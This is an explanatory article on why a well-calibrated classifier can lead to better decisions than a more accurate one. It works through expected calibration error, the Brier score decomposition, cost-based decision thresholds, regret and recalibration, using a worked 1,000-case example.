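# Accuracy versus calibration in deployed classifiers: when a less accurate but well-calibrated model is preferable

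## What do accuracy and calibration measure?

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, such as emails into spam and not spam, or scans into tumour and no tumour. Most classifiers produce a number before they produce a label. A *probabilistic classifier* gives a probability for each class, and its user takes the most probable class as the label. *Accuracy* measures how often the labels are right, and *calibration* measures how well the probabilities match how often each class actually occurs. For example, if a spam filter is calibrated, about 70% of the emails it rates as 70% likely to be spam are spam.

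One model can be more accurate than another but less well calibrated. A hospital or bank may then have to choose between the model that is right more often and the one whose stated probabilities it can trust. It can often avoid this choice by correcting the more accurate model's probabilities after training.

### The basic measures

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model assigns the highest probability to the true class. With two classes, usually called positive and negative, the model labels a case positive if its predicted probability of "positive" is above a threshold of 0.5, so predictions of 0.51 and 0.99 count the same toward accuracy.

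Calibration is a property of many predictions together. If a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 80% and the day stays dry, the forecast wasn't wrong, because it allowed for a dry day. *Classifier calibration*, a survey by Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2023), discusses a table of 123 rain forecasts that Hallenbeck published in 1920, grouped by stated probability. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49% (53%) and after 6 of the 18 between 30 and 39% (33%). A *reliability diagram* plots such pairs, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Most of Hallenbeck's lie a little above it, so it rained somewhat more often than the forecasts implied.

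The usual way to boil the diagram down to one number is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Split the predictions into bins of similar stated probability, take the gap between the average stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{observed}_m-\text{stated}_m\,\bigr|$$

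If each of Hallenbeck's forecasts is taken as the midpoint of its bin (0.45 for the 40 to 49% bin, and so on), the ECE is about 0.05. If forecasts of 50% or more in the same table are counted as "rain" and the rest as "no rain", 88 of the 123 are correct, an accuracy of 72%. Predicting "no rain" every time would have been 58% accurate.

With more than two classes, people often check only the model's *confidence*, the probability it gives to its most probable class. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines calibration this way, so that of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. A model is *overconfident* if its confidence is higher than the share of predictions it gets right, and *underconfident* if it is lower. As Silva Filho and colleagues warn, checking only the confidence is a much weaker test than requiring every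 class's probability to match its frequency, and later authors don't always notice the difference.

The ECE is a risky measure for choosing between models. The number of bins is somewhat arbitrary and changes the result. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) also demonstrates that, on a finite sample, a model can get a lower ECE by always predicting the average than by predicting the true probabilities.

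The *area under the ROC curve* (AUC) measures only how well a model ranks cases. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, halving every probability does not change it, so it gives no information about calibration.

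### Calibrated and useless, right and miscalibrated

Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town, and a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain every morning. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on 30% of the days with that forecast. But DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, call this forecaster "clearly useless" to anyone who already knows the long-run frequency of rain. That frequency is the *base rate*, and a model that always predicts it is the standard example of why models shouldn't be judged by calibration alone. With two equally common classes, such a model always predicts 0.5, and *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) adds that every choice of threshold then gives an error rate of one half.

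The same problem can be harder to notice in a good model. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, describes a classifier that assigns the same confidence to every prediction, equal to the classifier's accuracy. If it is right 90% of the time and always reports 0.9, its labels are useful and its confidence is calibrated, but the confidence doesn't help identify which 10% of the labels are wrong.

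A model can also be accurate but poorly calibrated. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) describes a two-class model that is always right but always gives the true class a probability of 0.8. At that confidence, one prediction in five should be wrong, but none is. If the model gave the true class a probability of 0.51 every time, its accuracy would still be 100%, but its ECE would be 0.49.

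Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, illustrates the independence of accuracy and calibration with two curves, one for the probabilities a model states on positive cases and one for those it states on negative cases. The less the curves overlap horizontally, the better the model separates the classes. Calibration depends on the curves' relative heights at each point. If the classes are equally common, the positive curve of a calibrated model must be four times as high as the negative one at a stated probability of 0.8. Simeone calls the horizontal separation "accuracy", but it is broader than the share of correct labels and needs its own name.

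### Splitting a proper score in two

That name comes from a third family of measures, which score the probabilities themselves. The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. (Brier's original version adds up the squares for both classes, so it is twice as large.) *Log loss* is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class. Lower is better for both. They differ most in how they treat confident mistakes, because the squared difference can never exceed 1, whereas log loss grows without limit as the probability given to the true class approaches zero.

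Both are *strictly proper scores*, meaning that the expected score is lowest only when the model predicts the true probability. If an event's true probability is 0.7, predicting 0.7 gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, predicting 0.9 gives 0.25, and predicting 1 gives 0.30. All three predictions have the same expected accuracy, 70%, because each produces the label "positive".

A proper score mixes two kinds of fault, and a line of algebra separates them. Take all the cases for which a model states the same probability *p*, and let *q* be the share of them that turn out positive. A share *q* of the group then has a squared error of (1 − *p*)², and the remaining share 1 − *q* has a squared error of *p*². The average is

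$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

Multiplying out either side gives *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*, so the two are equal. The first term on the right is the squared gap between the stated and the observed frequency, and it vanishes when *p* = *q*. The second term doesn't contain *p* at all. It measures how mixed the group is: zero if all its cases belong to one class, and 0.25 at most, when half are positive. Averaging over all the groups, weighted by size, gives

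$$\text{Brier score}=\underbrace{\text{average of }(p-q)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}+\underbrace{\text{average of }q(1-q)}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

The same thing works for every proper score, and Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, gives a short derivation. Write *s*(*p*, *q*) for the expected score from stating *p* when the true frequency is *q*. Then add and subtract *s*(*q*, *q*), the expected score from stating the truth:

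$$s(p,q)=\bigl[s(p,q)-s(q,q)\bigr]+s(q,q)$$

The equation holds for any function, but properness lets us treat the bracket as an error. It guarantees that stating the truth is at least as good as stating anything else, so the bracket can never be negative. For log loss, the bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and the last term is the entropy of the outcome within the group.

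Weather forecasters split scores this way long before machine learning researchers did. Silva Filho and colleagues trace the two-part form of the Brier score to Sanders in 1963. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a three-part version, which replaces the refinement error with the uncertainty of the event itself minus the "resolution", the degree to which the forecasts separate likely from unlikely cases. DeGroot and Fienberg then proved that every strictly proper score has a calibration part and a refinement part.

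The split is useful in practice because only the calibration error is easy to repair. Replacing every stated *p* with the frequency *q* observed for that value reduces the calibration error to zero and leaves the refinement error unchanged. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, uses this to define the calibration error in computable terms, as the score before the replacement minus the score after it. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, prove more generally that a model's refinement error is the lowest loss that any relabelling of its outputs can reach. Even perfect correction of the probabilities leaves this loss, and reducing it requires a model that separates the classes better.

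Suppose the two classes are equally common. Of the two extreme models described earlier, the one that always predicts 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, and the one that is always right at 0.51 has a score of 0.49², or about 0.24. Although the scores are almost the same, the first is entirely refinement error, which relabelling can't reduce because the model gives every case the same output. The second is entirely calibration error, so reading 0.51 as 1 and 0.49 as 0 would eliminate it.

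### Two models on 1,000 cases

Real models fall between these extremes. In a simplified example, 1,000 cases form three groups, and all the cases in a group have the same true probability of being positive.

| Cases | True rate | Positives | Model A states | Model B states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.95 | 190 | 0.99 | 0.575 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 40 | 0.03 | 0.575 |
| 600 | 0.02 | 12 | 0.001 | 0.02 |

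Model A distinguishes the three groups, but its probabilities are too extreme for all of them. Model B can't distinguish the first group from the second, so it gives both the same probability, 0.575, which is the correct rate for the two combined (230 positives in 400 cases).

Model A's accuracy is 93.8%. It labels the first group positive and is right 190 times, then labels the other two groups negative and is right 160 and 588 times, for a total of 938 correct labels. Model B labels the merged group positive and is right 230 times. With the 588 correct labels from the last group, its total is 818, or 81.8%. The models' labels differ only in the second group, where Model B labels 160 negatives as positive and Model A misses 40 positives.

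For the ECE, treat each stated value as its own bin. Model A's gaps are 0.04, 0.17 and 0.019:

$$0.2\times0.04+0.2\times0.17+0.6\times0.019=0.053$$

Model B has no gaps, so its ECE is 0. (With ten equal bins, Model A's 0.03 and 0.001 would share a bin. The answer would still be 0.053, because both are too low and the errors don't cancel.)

The two parts of Model A's Brier score are

$$\text{calibration: }\;0.2\times0.04^2+0.2\times0.17^2+0.6\times0.019^2=0.0063$$

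$$\text{refinement: }\;0.2\times0.95\times0.05+0.2\times0.20\times0.80+0.6\times0.02\times0.98=0.0533$$

which add up to 0.0596. Model B has only the second part:

$$0.4\times0.575\times0.425+0.6\times0.02\times0.98=0.1095$$

For comparison, the last column below belongs to a model that states the base rate of 0.242 for every case.

| | Model A | Model B | Base rate only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.8% | 81.8% | 75.8% |
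| ECE | 0.053 | 0 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.945 | 0.863 | 0.5 |
| Brier score | 0.060 | 0.110 | 0.183 |
| – calibration error | 0.006 | 0 | 0 |
| – refinement error | 0.053 | 0.110 | 0.183 |
| Log loss | 0.277 | 0.332 | 0.553 |

Model B has the better ECE, but it only ties with a model that uses no information about the individual case. Model A does better on every other measure. More than nine tenths of Model A's calibration error under the Brier score comes from the second group, where it predicts a 3% chance of a positive but one case in five is positive. How much harm that does depends on the consequences of missing a positive. Calibration error makes up about a tenth of Model A's Brier score but more than a quarter of its log loss.

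Model B's refinement error is 0.056 higher than Model A's because of *grouping loss*, the loss from giving one probability to cases whose true probabilities differ. Model A has no grouping loss, because all the cases within each of its groups have the same true probability. We can turn Model A's outputs into Model B's by replacing both 0.99 and 0.03 with 0.575, and 0.001 with 0.02. Bröcker shows that when one model's output is a function of another's in this way, the first model's refinement error can't be lower than the second's under any proper score.

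The total score has no such guarantee, because bad calibration can outweigh good refinement. Suppose Model A assigned more extreme probabilities of 1, 0 and 0 to the three groups. Its accuracy would still be 93.8%, and its Brier score would only rise to 0.062. But its log loss would be infinite, because it would have assigned a probability of 0 to 52 positives, and Model B would be far better by that score.

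It is tempting to read accuracy as the refinement part under another name. They do tend to move together, but small changes to Model A pull them apart:

- If Model A stated 0.55 instead of 0.03 for the second group, that group's labels would flip and accuracy would fall to 81.8%, the same as Model B's. The refinement error would stay at 0.053 and the AUC at 0.945, because the model would still separate the same three groups in the same order.
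- If Model A instead merged the second and third groups and stated their joint rate of 0.065, accuracy would stay at 93.8%, since both groups get the label "negative" anyway. The refinement error would rise to 0.058.
- If Model A stated 0.6 instead of 0.99 for the first group, neither accuracy nor refinement would change, and the calibration error would go from 0.006 to about 0.03.

Accuracy therefore measures neither calibration nor refinement directly. A calibration error affects accuracy only if it moves a probability across 0.5, and a loss of refinement does so only if it changes a predicted label. Berta and colleagues observe that classification error and refinement error both reflect how well a model tells the classes apart, but refinement error depends on the whole distribution of outputs, while classification error depends on a single threshold.

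*Calibration in One Go* (2026) compares the two broad ways to improve a model's calibration. *Recalibration*, also called post-hoc calibration, leaves the trained model unchanged and uses held-out data to learn a correction for its probabilities. *Training-time calibration* changes the loss, the labels or the training procedure so that the model produces better-calibrated probabilities without a later correction.

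An ideal recalibration would replace Model A's predicted probabilities of 0.99, 0.03 and 0.001 with 0.95, 0.20 and 0.02. Every label would stay the same, the ECE would be 0 and the Brier score would fall to 0.053, less than half of Model B's. Recalibration can't improve Model B, which is already calibrated. The 400 merged cases all have the same predicted probability, and a correction based only on that probability can't separate them.

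## When does a calibrated model lead to better decisions than a more accurate one?

A doctor uses a model's prediction to decide whether to order a biopsy, and a bank uses one to decide whether to block a payment. Acting on a case that turns out negative is a *false positive*, or false alarm, and failing to act on one that turns out positive is a *false negative*, or miss. One of these mistakes is usually more harmful than the other, so a model that makes fewer mistakes overall can still make more of the worse kind.

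### The decision threshold

Suppose a case has a true probability *q* of being positive. Acting on it is a mistake with probability 1 − *q*, at a cost of $C_{FP}$. Leaving it alone is a mistake with probability *q*, at a cost of $C_{FN}$. Acting is therefore worthwhile if

$$(1-q)\,C_{FP}\le q\,C_{FN}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q\ge t=\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

The value *t* is the *decision threshold*. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives it for machine learning. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) traces the medical version, the "therapeutic threshold", to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer.

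Each cost in the formula is the extra loss compared with the right decision for the same case. In a published colorectal cancer example that Rothblum and Yona repeat, missing a cancer has a value of −100, catching one −11, an unnecessary procedure −1, and leaving a healthy patient alone 0. A miss is therefore 89 worse than a catch, and an unnecessary procedure is 1 worse than leaving a healthy patient alone, so the threshold is 1/90, or about 1.1%. A patient with a 2% chance of cancer should have the procedure, even though the patient is almost certainly healthy.

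If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the threshold is 0.5 and the total cost is proportional to the number of mistakes, so the most accurate model also has the lowest total cost. Ranking models by accuracy therefore assumes equal costs, intentionally or not. Elkan points out that the same assumption is built into standard learning algorithms, which are designed to maximize accuracy and so implicitly use a threshold of 0.5.

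The threshold can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's credit card example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent purchase and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. If it approves the purchase, it loses the whole amount when the purchase is fraudulent and earns 2% of it when the purchase is legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 purchase if the chance of fraud is above about 15.5%, and a $1,000 purchase if it is above about 3.8%. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) handles such problems by giving every record its own threshold.

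### Models A and B with unequal costs

In the 1,000-case example, Model A assigns probabilities of 0.99, 0.03 and 0.001 to three groups with true rates of 0.95, 0.20 and 0.02. Model B, which is calibrated, assigns 0.575 to each of the first two groups and 0.02 to the third.

Suppose a miss costs 9 and a false alarm costs 1, which makes the threshold 0.1. Both models then lead us to act on the first group and to leave the third alone. The second group has a true rate of 0.20, so acting on it is right. Model B's 0.575 is above the threshold and Model A's 0.03 is below it. A user of Model A therefore misses 52 positives and raises 10 false alarms:

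$$52\times9+10\times1=478$$

A user of Model B misses only 12 positives, at the price of 170 false alarms:

$$12\times9+170\times1=278$$

Model A is more accurate and has the better Brier score, but it costs 200 more. If a miss costs 7 and a false alarm costs 3, the threshold is 0.3, so the second group is no longer worth acting on and Model A costs less. The costs of a miss and a false alarm add up to 10 in each row of the table so that the rows are comparable.

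| Miss / false alarm | Threshold | Model A | Model B | Model A, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 / 1 | 0.1 | 478 | 278 | 278 |
| 7 / 3 | 0.3 | 394 | 594 | 394 |
| 5 / 5 | 0.5 | 310 | 910 | 310 |

Moving the threshold between 0.03 and 0.575 changes how heavily each kind of mistake counts, but not either model's decisions. Model A's lead is 600 at a threshold of 0.5, shrinks by 20 with every 0.01 that the threshold falls, and is gone at 0.20. At 0.5 the more accurate model wins by definition, and its lead carries over to nearby thresholds, so a less accurate model can come out ahead only at a threshold some distance from 0.5.

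Going through all the possible thresholds gives a fuller picture.

| Threshold | Cheaper model | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.02 | B | A's 0.001 is too low for the third group |
| 0.02 to 0.03 | tie | both lead to the same decisions |
| 0.03 to 0.20 | B | A's 0.03 is too low for the second group |
| 0.20 to 0.95 | A | B merges the first two groups |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | B | A's 0.99 is too high for the first group |

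Model B leads to better decisions only when the decision threshold lies between a probability that Model A assigns and the true rate among the cases given that probability. At other thresholds, Model A's miscalibration is harmless. When the costs of the two kinds of error add up to 10, Model B's lead is never more than 340, while Model A's reaches 750 at a threshold of 0.575.

### What a wrong probability costs

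Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, work out the general rule behind these numbers. A decision rule that uses only the model's output has to treat all cases with the same output alike. If a share *q* of those cases is positive, acting on them instead of leaving them alone saves, per case,

$$q\,C_{FN}-(1-q)\,C_{FP}=(C_{FP}+C_{FN})(q-t)$$

The saving is positive when *q* is above *t*. So the best decision rule based on the output alone is to replace each stated probability with the observed frequency, then apply the cost-based threshold. People had long recommended recalibrating before making decisions, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues believe they were the first to prove it optimal in this setting.

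The same expression gives the *regret*, the expected utility lost compared with that best rule. For a case with stated probability *p* and observed frequency *q*,

$$\text{regret}=\begin{cases}(C_{FP}+C_{FN})\,|q-t| & \text{if } p \text{ and } q \text{ are on different sides of } t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For Model A's second group at a threshold of 0.1, the regret is 10 × |0.20 − 0.10| = 1 per case. The 200 cases in this group account for the whole difference between 478 and 278. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (2026) has the same result with the two costs scaled to add up to 1, so the regret is |*q* − *t*|.

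The formula does not include the distance between *p* and *q*, which calibration metrics measure. If Model A had predicted 0.09 for the second group instead of 0.03, its calibration would have been much better but its regret would have been the same. If it had predicted 0.11, its regret would have been zero. A badly miscalibrated model can therefore be perfectly good for one particular decision.

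Perez-Lebel and colleagues also prove that only a calibrated model has no miscalibration regret at any decision threshold. If a predicted probability differs from the actual outcome rate among cases given that prediction, a user whose threshold lies halfway between the two will make the wrong decision. This matters most when many users who weigh errors differently share one model.

A common check in medicine is whether using a model beats both acting on everybody and acting on nobody. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, shows that a model beats acting on nobody if the observed share of positives among flagged cases is above the threshold, and beats acting on everybody if the observed share among unflagged cases is below it. Model A passes easily at a threshold of 0.1, since 95% of its flagged cases are positive and only 6.5% of its unflagged ones. Its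 cost is 478, compared with 758 for acting on everybody and 2,178 for acting on nobody, but 200 of that 478 is avoidable. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, warn about this situation and count it as clinical harm, since the patients would have been better off with a recalibrated model.

### Moving the threshold instead

Model A's probabilities are wrong but in the right order, so we could also leave them unchanged and lower the threshold for acting. If we act on every case to which Model A assigns a probability of at least 0.02, we act on the first two groups and pay 278, the same as after recalibration. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that this *threshold adjustment* always removes the regret from miscalibration, as long as the observed frequency never falls as the predicted probability rises. The adjusted threshold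 is the predicted probability at which the observed frequency reaches *t*. Elkan had earlier recommended finding such a threshold by experiment for naive Bayes classifiers, simple models whose probabilities are usually too extreme but whose ranking tends to be correct.

Adjusting the threshold takes the same kind of labelled data as recalibration, because it requires finding the score at which the observed frequency crosses 0.1. The adjusted threshold is also correct for only one ratio of costs. Elkan's bank would need a different threshold for every purchase amount, whereas calibrated probabilities would work for all of them.

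Changing the cut-off may not be enough when higher outputs don't always correspond to higher true rates. Suppose a model's outputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 correspond to true rates of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.7, and costs justify acting when the true rate is above 0.2. The cases with outputs of 0.2 and 0.6 should then be acted on, and those with outputs of 0.4 should be skipped. No single cut-off on the model's output can do that, but recalibration can.

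*When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (Musayev, 2026) compared tuned thresholds with a threshold of 0.5 on 45 two-class tasks, using four types of model and choosing each tuned threshold on held-out data. It measured performance by F1, a score that combines the share of flagged cases that are positive with the share of positives that the model flags. The tuned threshold scored higher in 138 of the 180 combinations of task and model and lower in 31, with an average gain of 0.059.

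The gain in F1 had almost no correlation with ECE (−0.087), so worse-calibrated models didn't tend to gain more. This is weaker evidence about costly decisions than it looks, because F1 isn't a measure of cost. Its best threshold is also usually not 0.5, even for a perfectly calibrated model, so some of the gain is unrelated to miscalibration. In addition, 30 of the 45 tasks were synthetic.

Musayev's results suggest that the method helps less when positives are very rare. The gain was 0.12 with 15 to 40 negatives per positive, but only 0.045 with more than 100, probably because the held-out data then contained too few positives to set the threshold reliably. This is a practical limitation because the right threshold is furthest from 0.5 when events are rare and expensive.

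### What recalibration can't repair

At a threshold of 0.3, Model B has no calibration error but costs 200 more than Model A, and this part of the regret comes from grouping loss. Its predicted probability of 0.575 is correct on average for the 400 merged cases and above the threshold, so acting on all of them is the best decision that Model B's output allows. But half of them have a true rate of only 0.20, and acting on each of those costs 10 × |0.20 − 0.30| = 1 more than not acting.

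In real data nobody knows each case's true probability, so nobody can calculate this regret directly. Perez-Lebel and colleagues put bounds on it instead, using the variance *v* of the true probabilities among cases with the same output. (An earlier method of theirs estimates *v* by splitting those cases into regions with similar inputs and comparing how often each region is positive.)

The lower bound rests on a neat observation. Suppose the average rate *q* of a group is above *t*. If every single case in it is also above *t*, then acting on all of them is right and we lose nothing. But probabilities that all lie between *t* and 1 and average *q* can only vary so much. Their variance is at most (1 − *q*)(*q* − *t*). If the actual variance is larger, some cases must be on the wrong side of the threshold, and the regret per case is at least

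$$(C_{FP}+C_{FN})\,\max\bigl\{0,\;v-(1-q)(q-t)\bigr\}$$

When *q* is below *t*, the limit is *q*(*t* − *q*) instead. The upper bound is

$$\tfrac12\,(C_{FP}+C_{FN})\Bigl(\sqrt{v+(q-t)^2}-|q-t|\Bigr)$$

The true probabilities in Model B's merged group are 0.95 and 0.20, so the variance *v* is 0.375², or 0.141. At a threshold of 0.3, the limit is 0.425 × 0.275 = 0.117. The bounds on regret are therefore 0.24 and 0.95 per case, or 95 and 380 for all 400 cases, and the actual regret of 200 falls between them. At a threshold of 0.1, the limit rises to 0.202, which is more than the variance, so the lower bound drops to zero, which is also Model B's actual regret.

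As the average rate of a group approaches the threshold, the limit shrinks to zero, and any spread of true probabilities within the group will cause regret. Miscalibration causes little regret there, because |*q* − *t*| is small. Far from the threshold, the reverse is usually true. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore distinguish two regimes, one in which recalibration fixes most of the problem and one in which only a model that separates the cases better will help.

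The experiments tested this on hate-speech detection, where a platform damages its reputation by missing hate speech and loses content and users by flagging harmless posts. They covered six pretrained language models, 14 datasets and 11 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. One model was built for Portuguese and another for Tamil, so some models classified text quite unlike their training data.

For each combination, Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimated the regret from miscalibration and compared it with the actual gain from recalibrating the model with isotonic regression. This method fits the best non-decreasing curve from stated to observed frequencies. The estimates explained most of the variation in the gains (*r*² = 0.88). The ECE and three other measures of calibration error explained very little of it, as expected from the regret formula.

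More elaborate recalibration methods didn't improve on isotonic regression, which gave larger gains than the other four and was at least ten times as fast. The methods that beat it could separate cases that the original model had given the same score. They included retraining the model's last layer and stacking, which trains a second model on the inputs and the first model's output. These methods can be much slower, and stacking with boosted trees took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression.

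The extra gain from these methods was largest at thresholds around 0.5, and miscalibration did less harm when the threshold was close to the base rate. Model A fits this pattern, since its miscalibration does no harm at the base rate of 0.242. In Hoessly's analysis, probabilities that are too low tend to hurt decisions at thresholds below the base rate, while probabilities that are too high tend to hurt them at thresholds above it. So a threshold far from 0.5 removes the more accurate model's advantage, but its miscalibration usually does harm when the threshold is far from the base rate.

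### Why not always recalibrate Model A?

The table of costs shows that Model A, once recalibrated, ties with Model B at a threshold of 0.1 and beats it at 0.3. Recalibrated Model A is never worse at any threshold, because Model B's output is a function of Model A's, so anyone with Model A could make the same decisions as a user of Model B. Since recalibrating Model A is easy, there seems to be no reason ever to choose Model B.

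I think this objection is right more often than not, and a second argument supports it. To know that Model B is calibrated and Model A isn't, somebody normally has to compare both with real outcomes, and the same outcomes can be used to recalibrate Model A. This doesn't take many outcomes, because the user only needs to know which side of the threshold each group is on. A random sample of 250 labelled cases would contain about 50 from the second group. If that group's true rate is 0.20, there is a 95% chance that more than a tenth of those 50 are positive, which is enough to see that the group belongs above the threshold of 0.1, even though Model A gives it 0.03.

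The objection fails if the user can't access Model A's probabilities. If Model A is a commercial service that returns only the label, the user can't tell the second group from the third. Together they contain 52 positives in 800 cases, a rate of 0.065. Because this is below 0.1, the user leaves them all alone, for a total loss of 478, compared with 278 with Model B, and labelled data can't change that. Even when the user has full access, Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that changing a model already in use has its own costs and risks, and that regulation can restrict it.

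A model that gives probabilities but can't separate the second and third groups would have the same problem. It could be perfectly calibrated and 93.8% accurate and still lead to worse decisions at a threshold of 0.1 than Model B, which is 81.8% accurate. Both models would be calibrated, so Model B's advantage would come from separating the cases better near that threshold. Recalibrating the more accurate model makes it the best choice at every threshold only if its output contains all the information in the other model's output.

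A lack of labelled data from the place where the model will be used is a harder problem. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that, without further assumptions, labelled data from elsewhere plus unlabelled data from the new setting can't guarantee calibration. Two populations can have identical unlabelled data but different outcomes, so a correction that suits one will be wrong for the other.

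Afrin and Shihab also measured how often a correction fitted on one task worsens a model's Brier score on another. They tested eight *LLM judges*, language models that grade other models' answers and state how likely each answer is to be correct, on eight kinds of task, from school mathematics to summarization. Platt scaling, a standard two-parameter correction, worsened the score in 34% of transfers, compared with 13% for temperature scaling, which has only one parameter. When they fitted temperature scaling on just 16 labelled answers from the new task, it worsened the score in 9% of cases.

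Platt scaling fitted on the other seven tasks could also make decisions worse. In a test that accepted an answer only if the judge's confidence was at least 0.5, it raised the average loss from 0.507 to 0.728. It pushed so many scores below 0.5 that the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%. Each task had only 40 questions, and small models wrote all the answers, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, a few labels from the target task were clearly more useful than many from other tasks. A replication with answers from a different model gave the same ranking of the methods.

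Corrections also wear out when conditions change after the model goes into use. The evidence here is mostly about ECE and not about costs:

- *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) fitted a correction for a text model on clean text and then converted the text to capitals. The old correction achieved 63% of the improvement that a newly fitted one did. For a fine-tuned model, Maya-v1, it was about 38%.
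- *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) recalibrated an image classifier on some subtypes of each class and tested it on others. In the most favourable dataset, the ECE on the new subtypes fell from 19.3 to 8.3 percentage points, which was still six times the figure for the familiar ones.
- *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that under severe shifts, recalibration can leave image models worse calibrated than they were before.

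In the first two studies, the old correction was still better than none. None of the three studies is a reason to prefer Model B, because a shift can spoil its calibration too. Under changing conditions, Model B is the better choice only if there is reason to expect its probabilities to be better calibrated after a shift than Model A's corrected ones.

Such a reason doesn't have to come from new labels. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) recalibrates one model using a second, approximately calibrated model, normally chosen from prior knowledge about its model family. Model B could be used to recalibrate Model A in this way, but the correction would be limited by which cases Model B can distinguish. Simply replacing each of Model A's outputs with Model B's average prediction for the same cases would turn Model A into Model B, with the same saving at a threshold of 0.1 and the same loss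 at 0.3.

Someone who has only Model A, and no labels, can still guard against miscalibration by adjusting the decision threshold. Rothblum and Yona ask which threshold minimizes worst-case regret when all we know is that the ECE is at most α. They keep the cost-based threshold if it lies between α and 1 − α, lower it if it is below α, and raise it if it is above 1 − α. At a very low threshold, a miss is far worse than a false alarm, so lowering the threshold further guards against probabilities that are too low.

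The rule was tested on data from 2,159 patients with brain injuries. A model that predicted deaths was poorly calibrated for patients who had been short of oxygen, and at some thresholds using it was worse than having no model. The hedged threshold, with α set to 0.2, removed nearly all of that harm. When the model was well calibrated, though, hedging reduced the model's benefit.

Applying the rule to Model A wouldn't reduce the user's loss of 200. The model's ECE is 0.053, so the rule leaves any threshold between 0.053 and 0.947 unchanged, including the user's threshold of 0.1. The rule protects against the worst case at extreme thresholds, but it can't detect that the model's prediction of 0.03 for one group should have been 0.20.

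## Which measure should decide when costs are unknown or users differ?

If we know what a miss and a false alarm cost, we can choose between two models by their total cost. But developers often have to choose a model before anyone has settled the costs, and a single model may serve hospitals or banks that weigh the two mistakes differently. Any other measure they use rests on an assumption about these costs, and some assumptions are much more sensible than others.

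### Matching the measure to the decision

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, choose a measure based on whether the user decides each case independently or the cases compete for a limited number of places, and on whether anyone knows the decision threshold when choosing the model.

The table applies this to Models A and B from the 1,000-case example. Model A is more accurate but miscalibrated, and Model B is calibrated but can't separate the first two groups. The costs of a miss and a false alarm again total 10.

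| Situation | Suitable measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 (equal costs) | Accuracy | 93.8% | 81.8% |
| One known threshold, here 0.1 | Total cost | 478 | 278 |
| Room for exactly 200 cases | Positives among the top 200 | 190 | 115 |
| Limited room, size unknown | AUC | 0.945 | 0.863 |
| Any threshold from 0 to 1 | Brier score | 0.060 | 0.110 |
| Any threshold from 0.05 to 0.15 | Average cost over that range | 478 | 278 |

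Accuracy is the right measure only in the first row. Using it to compare models for prostate cancer screening would imply that missing a cancer, which can be fatal, is as bad as treating someone unnecessarily, which can cause erectile dysfunction.

For a single known threshold, medical researchers often report the *net benefit* instead of the total cost. To calculate it, they multiply the false positives by the odds of the threshold, subtract the result from the true positives, and divide by the number of cases. At a threshold of 0.1 the odds are 1 to 9, so each false positive cancels a ninth of a true positive. Model A's net benefit is (190 − 10/9)/1,000, or 0.189, and Model B's is (230 − 170/9)/1,000, or 0.211. At any one threshold, net benefit and total cost rank models the same way.

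When capacity is limited, only the order of the cases matters. If a hospital has 200 places and uses Model A, it fills them with the first group, which contains 190 positives. Model B gives 400 cases the same probability, so the hospital has to pick 200 of them at random and finds about 115 positives. Model A's poor calibration does no harm here, as long as at least 200 patients would benefit from a place. If nobody knows the number of places in advance, the AUC is a reasonable summary.

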